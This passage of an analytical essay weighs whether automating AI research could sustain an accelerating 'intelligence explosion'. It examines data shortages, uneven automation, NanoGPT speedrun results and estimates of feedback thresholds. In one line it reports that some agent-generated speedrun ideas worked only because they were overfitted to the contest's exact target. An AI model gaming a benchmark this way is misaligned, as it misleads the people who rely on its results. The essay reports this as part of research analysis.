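N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of text it learns from. The other letters are constants. Suppose both exponents are 1/3 and a model's error is 0.2 above the floor, half because the model is small and half because the text is limited. Making the model eight times as large halves the part due to model size. With eight times as much text as well, the error falls to 0.1 above the floor. Without more text, it falls only to 0.15 above the floor, and no increase in model size can bring it below 0.1.

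A shortage of data therefore weakens the core feedback loop's link from better algorithms to more capable models, which can be enough to make an acceleration fizzle out.

Better algorithms can also get more out of the same text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls this growth in "effective data". If algorithms become eight times as good at learning from text, the data term in the example halves with no new documents. Ho and colleagues estimate from the results of about 230 models that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

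Cunningham and colleagues cite this study as evidence against a data bottleneck because they read it as showing that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting". If that continues, a fixed stock of text will become more and more valuable.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because D counts only the amount of text. If companies also trained on better text each year, the formula would count the improvement as algorithmic progress. The past growth in effective data may therefore have depended partly on better text. By contrast, an earlier study of image recognition, which Ho and colleagues describe, found that most progress saved compute rather than data.

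### How much algorithmic progress is data progress?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly came from data. The open model Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as the older Llama 2 but is far more capable, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge numbers of artificial maths, coding and quiz questions like those in capability tests. Millidge bases this argument on experience in the field and presents no detailed measurements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, since the term covers better data too.

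Millidge proposed testing old and new training methods on old and new data, using the same compute each time. Dwarkesh Patel's website has since published an experiment of this kind, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The experimenters trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

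The experimenters describe the two improvements as mostly independent. If they were, they should together have reduced the compute about 44-fold. The measured annual gain implies only about a 15-fold reduction over the six years, so either the improvements overlap or the estimates are noisy.

The runs were also tiny, using a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26-operation run. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text. Many improvements in model design help only in large runs, which would otherwise break down or run out of memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of switching to transformers also grew with scale. At the size of today's leading models, data probably accounts for a smaller share of pretraining progress than this experiment suggests. But the experiment left out expert demonstrations, graded tasks and synthetic data (training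 data that AI generates), and much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

Most of the collections were different selections from the same web crawl, and better selection can improve the data only so much. Cunningham and colleagues also regard filtering pretraining text as a one-time boost. They think the data for later training is easier for companies to expand, and that AI could help design it.

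Ryan Greenblatt, cited in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, points out that automated researchers could do much of this selection by training models on different collections and comparing the results. Data progress might then speed up a great deal. But if the stock of text is fixed, faster selection also exhausts it sooner, so the speedup could be temporary.

### Can companies buy or make what they need?

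*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year. The companies spend tens of billions on compute, and some of that compute goes to producing data. Transformer reports guesses of around 20%, which would add billions more to each company's spending on data.

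The suppliers' revenues give a rough idea of the market's size. Forethought cites reports that Mercor, a marketplace for credentialed experts, was taking in about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and that Surge AI's revenue was around $1 billion. These figures overstate what AI companies pay for expert work, because they include the suppliers' margins, routine labelling and sales to other customers. For one project, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

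An input's share of spending is a rough guide to its elasticity, so if data took a fifth of the budget, 1% more data would raise output by about 0.2%. That would make data important but not dominant. However, this estimate doesn't account for data that money can't buy. If only fifty people in the world have a skill, a company may spend little on their demonstrations and still need more demonstrations.

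Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement-learning environments for leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a limited supply of human expertise severely constrains the work. For instance, to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, his company needs specialists in such attacks, and the number of top specialists it can hire is limited. McIntyre warns that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

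AI can make its own data most easily where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can attempt a million maths problems, and the solutions that pass a check can be used to train its successor. Reinforcement learning works similarly and can make a model perform better than any human example. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours of playing against itself.

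Without a reliable check on its outputs, a model may train on its own mistakes. Forethought acknowledges that synthetic data often teach a model less than human data do, and that mixing in some human data often works better than using synthetic data alone. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did not test synthetic data. It predicts that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if the benefits of synthetic data turn out to be small, though it gives no particular reason to think they will be.

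### Skills that nobody has recorded

A deeper problem is that the data for most skills may not exist anywhere. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that companies lack the data for it to practise most things. Coding is an exception because the internet contains the code itself, whereas for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

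Getting more out of each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed asks how much progress AI would have made in coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data. In this view, most skills still lack a comparable source of data.

Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. An AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is realistic or whether its performance is really improving. Even in coding, people who maintain real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts in the real world. For example, a simulation can't reveal what customers will pay for a product if they don't yet know themselves.

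Long projects make the shortage worse. If a maths problem takes a model ten minutes, a company could grade the answer, adjust the model and try again more than 50,000 times a year. If a project takes three months, there is time for only four rounds a year. Running a thousand projects at once produces more results per round, but no extra rounds. Existing records of long projects usually contain the finished product and leave out the wrong turns and changes of plan that led to it.

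Companies could partly remedy a shortage of long examples by grading each step of a project instead of only the result, which Forethought expects to bring a large one-time increase in data. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a technique called YaRN lets models perform well on long texts after training mostly on short ones, but reading a long project's files is not the same as running the project. METR's time horizons are better evidence that progress can continue, because they have kept doubling every few months despite any shortage of long examples. However, the software tasks METR uses are unusually easy to check.

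Reed mainly disputes that automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every other field. Reed could be right about that even if AI research itself sped up enormously. The core feedback loop needs AI to be good at AI research, and AI companies do plenty of that research in-house. Forethought points out that these companies can study where their models fail at it, ask their own experts for help, and write new tests and demonstrations. At OpenAI, agents already work alongside researchers every day, and that work can produce more data.

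Even so, Transformer reports that Reed expects a shortage of data to slow the automation of research. Judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and making their chips all depend on knowledge that people have never written down. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of recordings just to begin. The first attempt would fail, and such delays could add several years.

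### Learning from less data

Forethought replies that a software intelligence explosion does not need a growing supply of data. The forecasts are based on past software progress, defined as reaching the same capabilities with less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of text could hardly grow, because training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text. A company that doubled the text would have to halve the model or train for twice as long.

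This answers the worry about quantity only if software progress has reduced the amount of data models need. Forethought admits in the same article that it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from a given amount of data. The models still learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person reads or hears in a lifetime. If past progress came mostly from better data, as Millidge believes, extrapolating it does not show that AI researchers will learn to train models on less data.

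Forethought expects automated researchers to find more efficient ways of learning, since human brains prove it is possible. The researchers might improve the training algorithms, generate better synthetic data or search for an entirely new approach. They might also improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from what it has just read without changing its parameters. This already takes far fewer examples than training, though it is less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods. Forethought is unsure whether better training algorithms alone will match the efficiency of human learning, but expects some combination of these methods to succeed.

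### Would an efficient learner work outside the data centre?

The automated researchers would develop their new learning methods mostly on digital tasks with checkable answers. Forethought argues that these methods could still work on other tasks, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved when people lived by hunting, but they can also do string theory.

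The first two examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero could learn quickly because a computer can play huge numbers of games and the rules determine who won. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars, which developed in a similar way but took decades because safety and other practical concerns limit the speed of each round of learning.

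The brain is a better example, since people do learn unfamiliar subjects from few examples. A teenager, for instance, can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. But the brain evolved in the physical world, where our ancestors faced many kinds of problems. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could choose between learning algorithms without a similar variety of problems. Forethought answers that evolution did not select for the ability to learn string theory, whereas companies can test whether learning transfers to new subjects and keep the methods that pass.

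Forethought suggests doing this in stages. Researchers would develop a method on maths and coding, then see how quickly it learns a computer game, specialised accounting software or an old government IT system, and finally try a few real-world tasks. This is a sensible test, and companies could start it now. Success would show that the method can cope with unfamiliar software. It would be weaker evidence about open-ended work, because even an obscure accounting program gives clear feedback when an entry is wrong, while a researcher who picks a mediocre problem may not find out for years, if ever.

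Today's models give mixed evidence about transfer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have prepared models for these conditions. This evidence is weak because the data include only about a year of models from before the acceleration. It also concerns what trained models can do, so it doesn't refute the claim that learning algorithms transfer well.

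If an efficient learner existed, gathering real-world data for it could be fairly quick. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience in a job. Companies might refuse to share data that give them a competitive advantage. An AI company could offer to train a separate model for each, so that no competitor benefits, although this would be slower than pooling the data. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. Reed's TSMC example suggests a longer delay, but by then the acceleration in AI research would already have happened.

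### A slower explosion or a fizzle?

Forethought accepts that better software depends on better data and that improving the data will get harder. Companies now improve data mainly by drawing on human skill, for example by paying experts or turning existing software into graded tasks. Once AI is better than the best people, it can't improve further by copying them. It then has to make better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one, which uses scarce compute.

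Forethought argues that this makes every later step harder by about the same amount, so it slows progress once but doesn't prevent acceleration. In the made-up example below, each step would normally take three quarters as long as the one before.

| Effect of the data shortage | Months for each step |
|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 2.3, 1.7, … |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5, … |
| The delay factor starts at 1.5 and grows by half each time | 6, 6.8, 7.6, 8.5, … |

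The second row is Forethought's case, and the arithmetic is right. The third row shows how much depends on the handicap staying constant. The handicap might well grow in open-ended work, because although people can often judge an answer they could not have produced, their judgement becomes less reliable the further AI gets ahead of them. But more capable AI should be better at making and checking data, which could keep the handicap constant or even shrink it.

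The same uncertainty affects r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r has been 1.2 and two thirds of the growth in efficiency came from better data. If each improvement in data now takes 50% more work than it used to, r remains 1.2 and progress still accelerates. But if doubling research effort now yields half as many doublings from data, r falls to 0.8 and progress fizzles out. Past estimates of r can't rule this out, because they come from a period when companies could still draw on human skill.

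Forethought also considers the possibility that data quality has been getting harder to improve as it approached the human level. Past trends would then already include that slowdown, and progress might accelerate more easily once AI has passed that level. But in many fields the data are already close to the human level, and software progress may not have slowed, which suggests to Forethought that the whole effect is small.

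New ideas create a separate problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand transformers because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them. If AI researchers invent something equally important, their successors will have only a few reports to learn from. They could be worse at using the new method than the old one, and AI might even fall behind human researchers again. AI could write the missing explanations and examples itself, though this would take resources. The problem disappears once models can learn a new method from a few reports.

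Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It measures that time from the point when a company's AI systems, working without people, could make as much research progress as its human researchers could without modern AI. A reader of the Forethought newsletter questions whether a self-sustaining acceleration is possible before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The reader argues that good research judgement has to keep up with a fast-changing field, and that a slow learner's judgement would always be out of date.

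If that is right, AI has to learn efficiently before the explosion can happen, whereas Forethought expects the explosion to produce efficient learning. People might still discover efficient learning with AI's help, but more slowly. Forethought answers that AI could make up for slow learning with speed, numbers and constant checking, while people handle the parts of research with little data. But it concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. The length of the delay depends on whether practice on some research tasks improves a model at others, or whether companies have to build training data for nearly every part of the job.

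## What if AI speeds up only some parts of AI research, or only some skills?

Even with plenty of data and chips, an acceleration could fizzle out if AI helps unevenly, as the last two reasons on METR's list describe. The algorithms that AI can't improve could eventually limit how much the whole model improves. And if AI got better at research but not at other valuable work, algorithms could keep improving faster and faster while most of the economy changed little.

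### How a growth spurt ends

Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that in a training run, a model attempts practice tasks and then learns from the results. Both processes have an efficiency of 2, so each takes half a unit of compute. The whole run takes one unit, and A is 1. AI then makes the practice attempts ten times as efficient. They now take 0.05 units, but the learning still takes 0.5, so A rises only to about 1.8. Even if the attempts took no compute, A could not exceed 2.

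| Improvement in A₂ | Compute for the whole run | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain in A from another 1% on A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2-fold | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

The last column shows the elasticity of overall efficiency to A₂, which is one link in the feedback loop. As this elasticity falls towards zero, better practice attempts stop making the next model more capable, and the growth spurt ends.

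A company that tracked only the process AI was improving could miss this. Suppose that process has a self-feedback of 0.4, and that 1% more overall efficiency makes AI improve the process 3% faster. The process's efficiency then keeps accelerating until it reaches four times its starting level. But overall efficiency stops accelerating earlier, when the process is one and a half times as efficient as at the start, because each further gain in the process adds less to the total.

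The example holds A₁ fixed, but people would keep trying to raise it, and they could leave the practice attempts to AI. If they doubled A₁, the ceiling on overall efficiency would rise from 2 to 4. In the long run, overall progress would be about as fast as people's progress on the process that AI couldn't improve.

The gains from some improvements multiply rather than add. Chip code that runs twice as fast can halve the chip time that almost any training method needs, so it still helps when work on training methods stalls. But there is also a limit to how much faster the code can get.

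### Low ceilings and cheap tests

Kernels have a low ceiling and can run out of room after a few improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that sped up an important kernel for training Gemini by 23%. If that kernel had started at 50% of its maximum efficiency, three such improvements would take it to 93%, and a fourth would be impossible. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, doubling the efficiency of every kernel is worth less than eight months of progress.

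Training methods have no such obvious limit. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that if AI's self-improvement is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from changes to how models learn, because every later training run inherits them.

AI may still make its biggest early contributions in areas with limited room for improvement, because that work is often easy to check. An engineer can find out within minutes whether a change makes a model answer faster without making its answers worse. An agent that tries a thousand such changes overnight will probably find a few that work. A new architecture, or basic design for the model, is much harder to judge, because small training runs can give misleading results and a large one can cost millions of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with inference, and with getting better results out of finished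 models, than with architectures.

### What AI has found in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must use eight chips of a given type and train the 124-million-parameter model to a set accuracy at predicting text, but they can change almost everything else. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) examines the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

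A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified each record by how obvious the idea was. Upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting counted as shallow, and an adaptation that took real expertise counted as moderate. A novel idea counted as deep, and new research that others widely adopted counted as a breakthrough. The researcher also noted whether contributors had imported the idea unchanged, adapted it or invented it for the contest.

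Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas added a factor of only about 1.5. Imported ideas contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones 3-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold. An AI that never produced a deep idea could therefore still cause a large growth spurt by applying what others had already discovered. But the supply of such discoveries dwindles, and contributors went from inventing only one of the ideas in the first 20 records to inventing a third of those in later records.

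The deeper ideas can also be more useful outside the contest. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, cut training time by 21% in the third record. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, later adopted it.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two agents improved kernels, one made training across several chips more efficient, and one adjusted the training schedule. The last agent also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR classified none of the four ideas as deep or as a breakthrough.

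This is only weak evidence that agents can't have deep ideas, because most recent human records didn't rely on deep ideas either. Nobody knows how much people guided the agents, how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed. The contest also covers only one part of AI research, at a tiny scale.

In July, METR ran a more controlled test, in which it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing costs and started them from the 78th record. According to *Expenditure horizon* by METR (2026), the best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. METR estimates very roughly that human contributors need about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of labour, for each 1% speedup. On that estimate, people with the same $10,000 would have sped up training more than any of the models did.

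The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from these two models but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced around 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer was more impressed by GPT-5.5's new way of loading training data, which the model found by timing the steps of its own runs. Some of the rejected ideas worked only because they were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target.

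### Low-hanging fruit

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If s is the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is

s × e^(−hH − aG) + (1 − s) × e^(−hH)

Here H and G are the amounts spent on human and agent labour, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money. With $1,000 each, the agent might pick 38% of the apples and the person 10%. At about $9,000 each, they have picked about the same share. With $20,000 each, the person has picked 86%, while the agent is still at 60%. A second copy of the agent doesn't help, because it can't reach the remaining 40% either.

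Each new model therefore brings a burst of progress, which ends once the model has found the improvements it is capable of finding. Whether these bursts add up to a self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much more improvement a slightly more capable model could find. The acceleration would sustain itself if, each time agents' time horizon doubles, the improvements they find more than double the time horizon of the next generation.

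Under the same model, the size of a jump is weak evidence of whether it will last. Agents look most impressive when a company first uses them on code that only people have optimised. If the company runs the same agents on that code again a month later, they will find less to improve.

Steep diminishing returns also affect a feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues add in an appendix. When AI makes inference more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve training. This loop could push the total above the threshold even if the core loop alone were too weak. But it depends on the extra AI researchers continuing to find improvements, and Cunningham and colleagues take METR's July results as a sign that the loop is currently weak.

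### Is the reach growing?

Newer models do better in another version of the speedrun, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. Contestants can change only the method for adjusting the parameters and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents. The better one, using Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. The agents worked by combining and tuning methods that people had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

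Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares later models with a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the two, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 had closed only about 41% after 24 hours, but its best run lasted almost nine days. So it still had useful ideas after the first day, although a simple reading of the apple-picking model might suggest that it would run out by then. Some of those ideas may again have come from people.

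Chi and colleagues tested more directly whether agents change how models learn. They gave agents ten research programs, each with its own training algorithm, and four hours on one chip to improve each algorithm. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 only adjusted things like the length of training, while 122 changed how the model learns. On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, the first group averaged 0.126 and the second averaged 0.226.

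When the agents had more time to reason, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%. That suggests agents often avoid this kind of work even when they are capable of it. Their average score with the extra time was still only 0.196. But a score of 1 is an unrealistic standard, because it can mean answering every question correctly, so a low score doesn't show that human researchers would have done much better.

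*A-Train* (2026) describes a single coding agent that redesigned both a training program's learning algorithm and the code that runs it on the chips, so the range of AI research that AI can improve is already growing. The acceleration can continue only if AI becomes able to improve more parts of the research before the easier improvements run out.

### Better algorithms without broader skills

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value more generally. Only the narrow ones are part of the core feedback loop. So if AI learned to improve every algorithm, the loop could sustain an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency even while AI got hardly any better at negotiating contracts or managing a hospital.

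Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. Suppose that at first, 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises broad capabilities by 0.5%. The superelasticity measures how this effect changes as algorithms improve. If it is −0.3, the effect shrinks by about 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

total elasticity for algorithms + superelasticity > 1

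If the total elasticity is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3, they sum to 0.9. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, while progress in broad capabilities slows down.

| Rise in algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Broad gain from 1% more efficiency | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times the original | 0.5% | 1 times the original |
| 10-fold | 1.6 times | 0.25% | 0.8 times |
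| 1,000-fold | 4 times | 0.06% | 0.5 times |

If the superelasticity stayed at −0.3, broad capabilities could never rise more than about fivefold in this example, however good the algorithms became. At −0.1, the sum would be 1.1, and broad capabilities would accelerate too. So even if AI learns other skills more slowly than AI research, broad capabilities could still accelerate unless the gap widens quickly enough to cancel out the acceleration in algorithms.

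Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero for capabilities as a whole. In their plot, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the benefit of improving them hasn't been shrinking either. This offers some reassurance to anyone hoping for broad progress. But the index is built from benchmarks, which need answers that someone can score, so it could keep rising in a straight line while progress slowed in work that is hard to score.

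One reason to expect such a slowdown is that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so improving algorithms may be one of the easier skills for AI to master. Another is that shortages of data hold back messier work more. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones. They expect the acceleration to extend to other work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and perhaps to bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry, with slow progress elsewhere.

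### How much spills over?

Mathematics fits this prediction well. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's problems and that about six hundred remained unsolved. AI has since proved far more famous conjectures.

The effect on ordinary business is much less visible. Executives in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4% on average over the next three years. But firms may be slow to use AI, so this doesn't show that its broad capabilities are weak. Software gives a cleaner comparison. METR found that maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. Passing a test and doing the job well are therefore different skills, though the first may help with the second.

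*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spillover in small models. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised maths problems whose answers a program could check. Others practised open-ended conversation and were scored by a second AI model trained on human preferences.

| Training | Score on a maths test | Score on a coding test | Win rate in open-ended conversation |
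|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 59% | 4% |
| Maths with checked answers | 80% | 83% | 30% |
| Conversation scored by a model | 79% | 82% | 61% |

Maths practice helped a lot with conversation. It produced less than half the gain from conversation practice on one test and about 70% on another, so the size of the spillover depends on the test. Maths practice also helped with coding, although the maths problems contained almost no programming.

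The results also hint at a negative superelasticity, because extra practice on questions with checkable answers seems to have stopped improving conversation. Another model had trained on 46 times as many of these questions, from many subjects, yet its win rate in conversation was still only 30%. However, these models were tiny by current standards, and an AI judged the conversations. The untrained model was also so poor at conversation that some of the early gain may have come from simply learning to give a proper answer. The experiment shows that skills can spill over from checkable tasks to conversation, but chatting well is still far from doing a professional's work.

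Current evidence of acceleration has the same limitation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to complex real-world work. Results on such tasks would look much the same whether the acceleration was narrow or broad.

Spillover could also come from the research itself, if AI found the kind of efficient learning algorithm that Forethought expects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even an AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover one, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But finding it would probably require a deep idea that takes a lot of compute to test, and agents' successes in the NanoGPT speedrun have mostly come from shallower ideas that take little compute to test.

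## Do current estimates put the feedback above or below the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three numbers, two of which can be roughly estimated from data on past models. The third, how much a better model speeds up research, is close to a guess. In their note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

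### The 15% threshold

When progress is steady, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

return to research × elasticity of research effort to capabilities × elasticity of capabilities to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, which is roughly what Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models in 2024. Research effort combines researchers, experiments and AI labour, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of chips have each about tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples too. The return is then 1, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.

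They measure capabilities by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each extra point multiplies capabilities by the same factor. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives an elasticity of capabilities to compute of about 6.5. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 points and a 10% gain adds about 0.6.

With these two values, the product exceeds 1 if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, each improvement leads to another of the same size. For example, making algorithms 10% more efficient adds 0.6 points to the next model, which raises research effort by 10%, and that eventually makes algorithms another 10% more efficient.

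Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

### Where the 9% comes from

No study measures how much research effort an extra ECI point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the period since coding agents arrived. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and a METR experiment with experienced programmers found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point.

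The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, so each improvement leads to just over half as much further improvement. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain in productivity.

The end points don't quite match, because the fourfold gain is for Mythos Preview while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8. But a fourfold gain would reach the threshold only if the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview were nine points or less. The gain also falls slightly, to about 7% a point, if AI already made people 1.3 times as productive in early 2025.

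### How fast do algorithms improve?

Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress exceed threefold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is sixfold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

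If the same research effort produced more progress, the return to research is higher and the threshold is lower. The table applies the economists' formula to different growth rates. Only the 15% in the top left corner is their own result, and the other figures are simple calculations from the formula.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research effort grows 3-fold a year | If effort grows 4-fold | If effort grows 6-fold |
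|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 9% | 12% |

Assuming effort grows threefold, the estimated gain of 9% a point roughly equals the threshold if efficiency grows sixfold and exceeds it if efficiency grows tenfold. At the ends of Ho's interval, the threshold would be 24% and 4%. The conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore depends heavily on the growth rate of efficiency, which researchers know only very roughly.

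But effort has probably grown more than threefold a year recently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals presumably include spending on serving customers, but compute grows faster than spending because chips get cheaper. AI labour also adds to the growth. If AI researchers took 5% of the research budget and their number grew a hundredfold in a year, total effort would grow about 3.6-fold instead of threefold.

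The way researchers estimate algorithmic progress creates another problem for the lower thresholds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so the differences between them show how much extra compute improves capability. The study then attributes to algorithms any improvement in the best models that compute cannot explain. This method gives an estimate of fourfold algorithmic progress a year using the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The less capability extra compute adds within a family, the more of the improvement the method attributes to algorithms.

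High estimates of algorithmic progress therefore tend to go with a low elasticity of capabilities to compute. The table doesn't reflect this, since it combines the sixfold estimate with an elasticity of 6.5 from a different comparison. A rough conversion of the average Llama result to the ECI scale gives an elasticity of only 4 to 5. Combining this with sixfold growth gives a threshold of 13–15%, close to the original.

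The threshold depends on how many ECI points better algorithms add each year. They add about 7 in the economists' calibration, and 7 to 9 with the Llama figures. Tenfold growth and an elasticity of 6.5 would imply 15 points a year, which is as much as the best models have gained from all sources. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. A 7% threshold therefore requires algorithms to have produced nearly all recent progress. That is an extreme assumption, though a possible one given how little compute Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

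Ho also has doubts about the tenfold figure. It implies that DeepSeek-V3 is a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and larger training runs explain much of the difference. Training runs may not be able to keep growing with a fixed number of chips, so Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely, despite the faster progress.

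MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. Companies that are catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models, which a company at the frontier can't do, so this figure is weak evidence of how quickly a leading company's own feedback loop runs.

### How much do surveys exaggerate?

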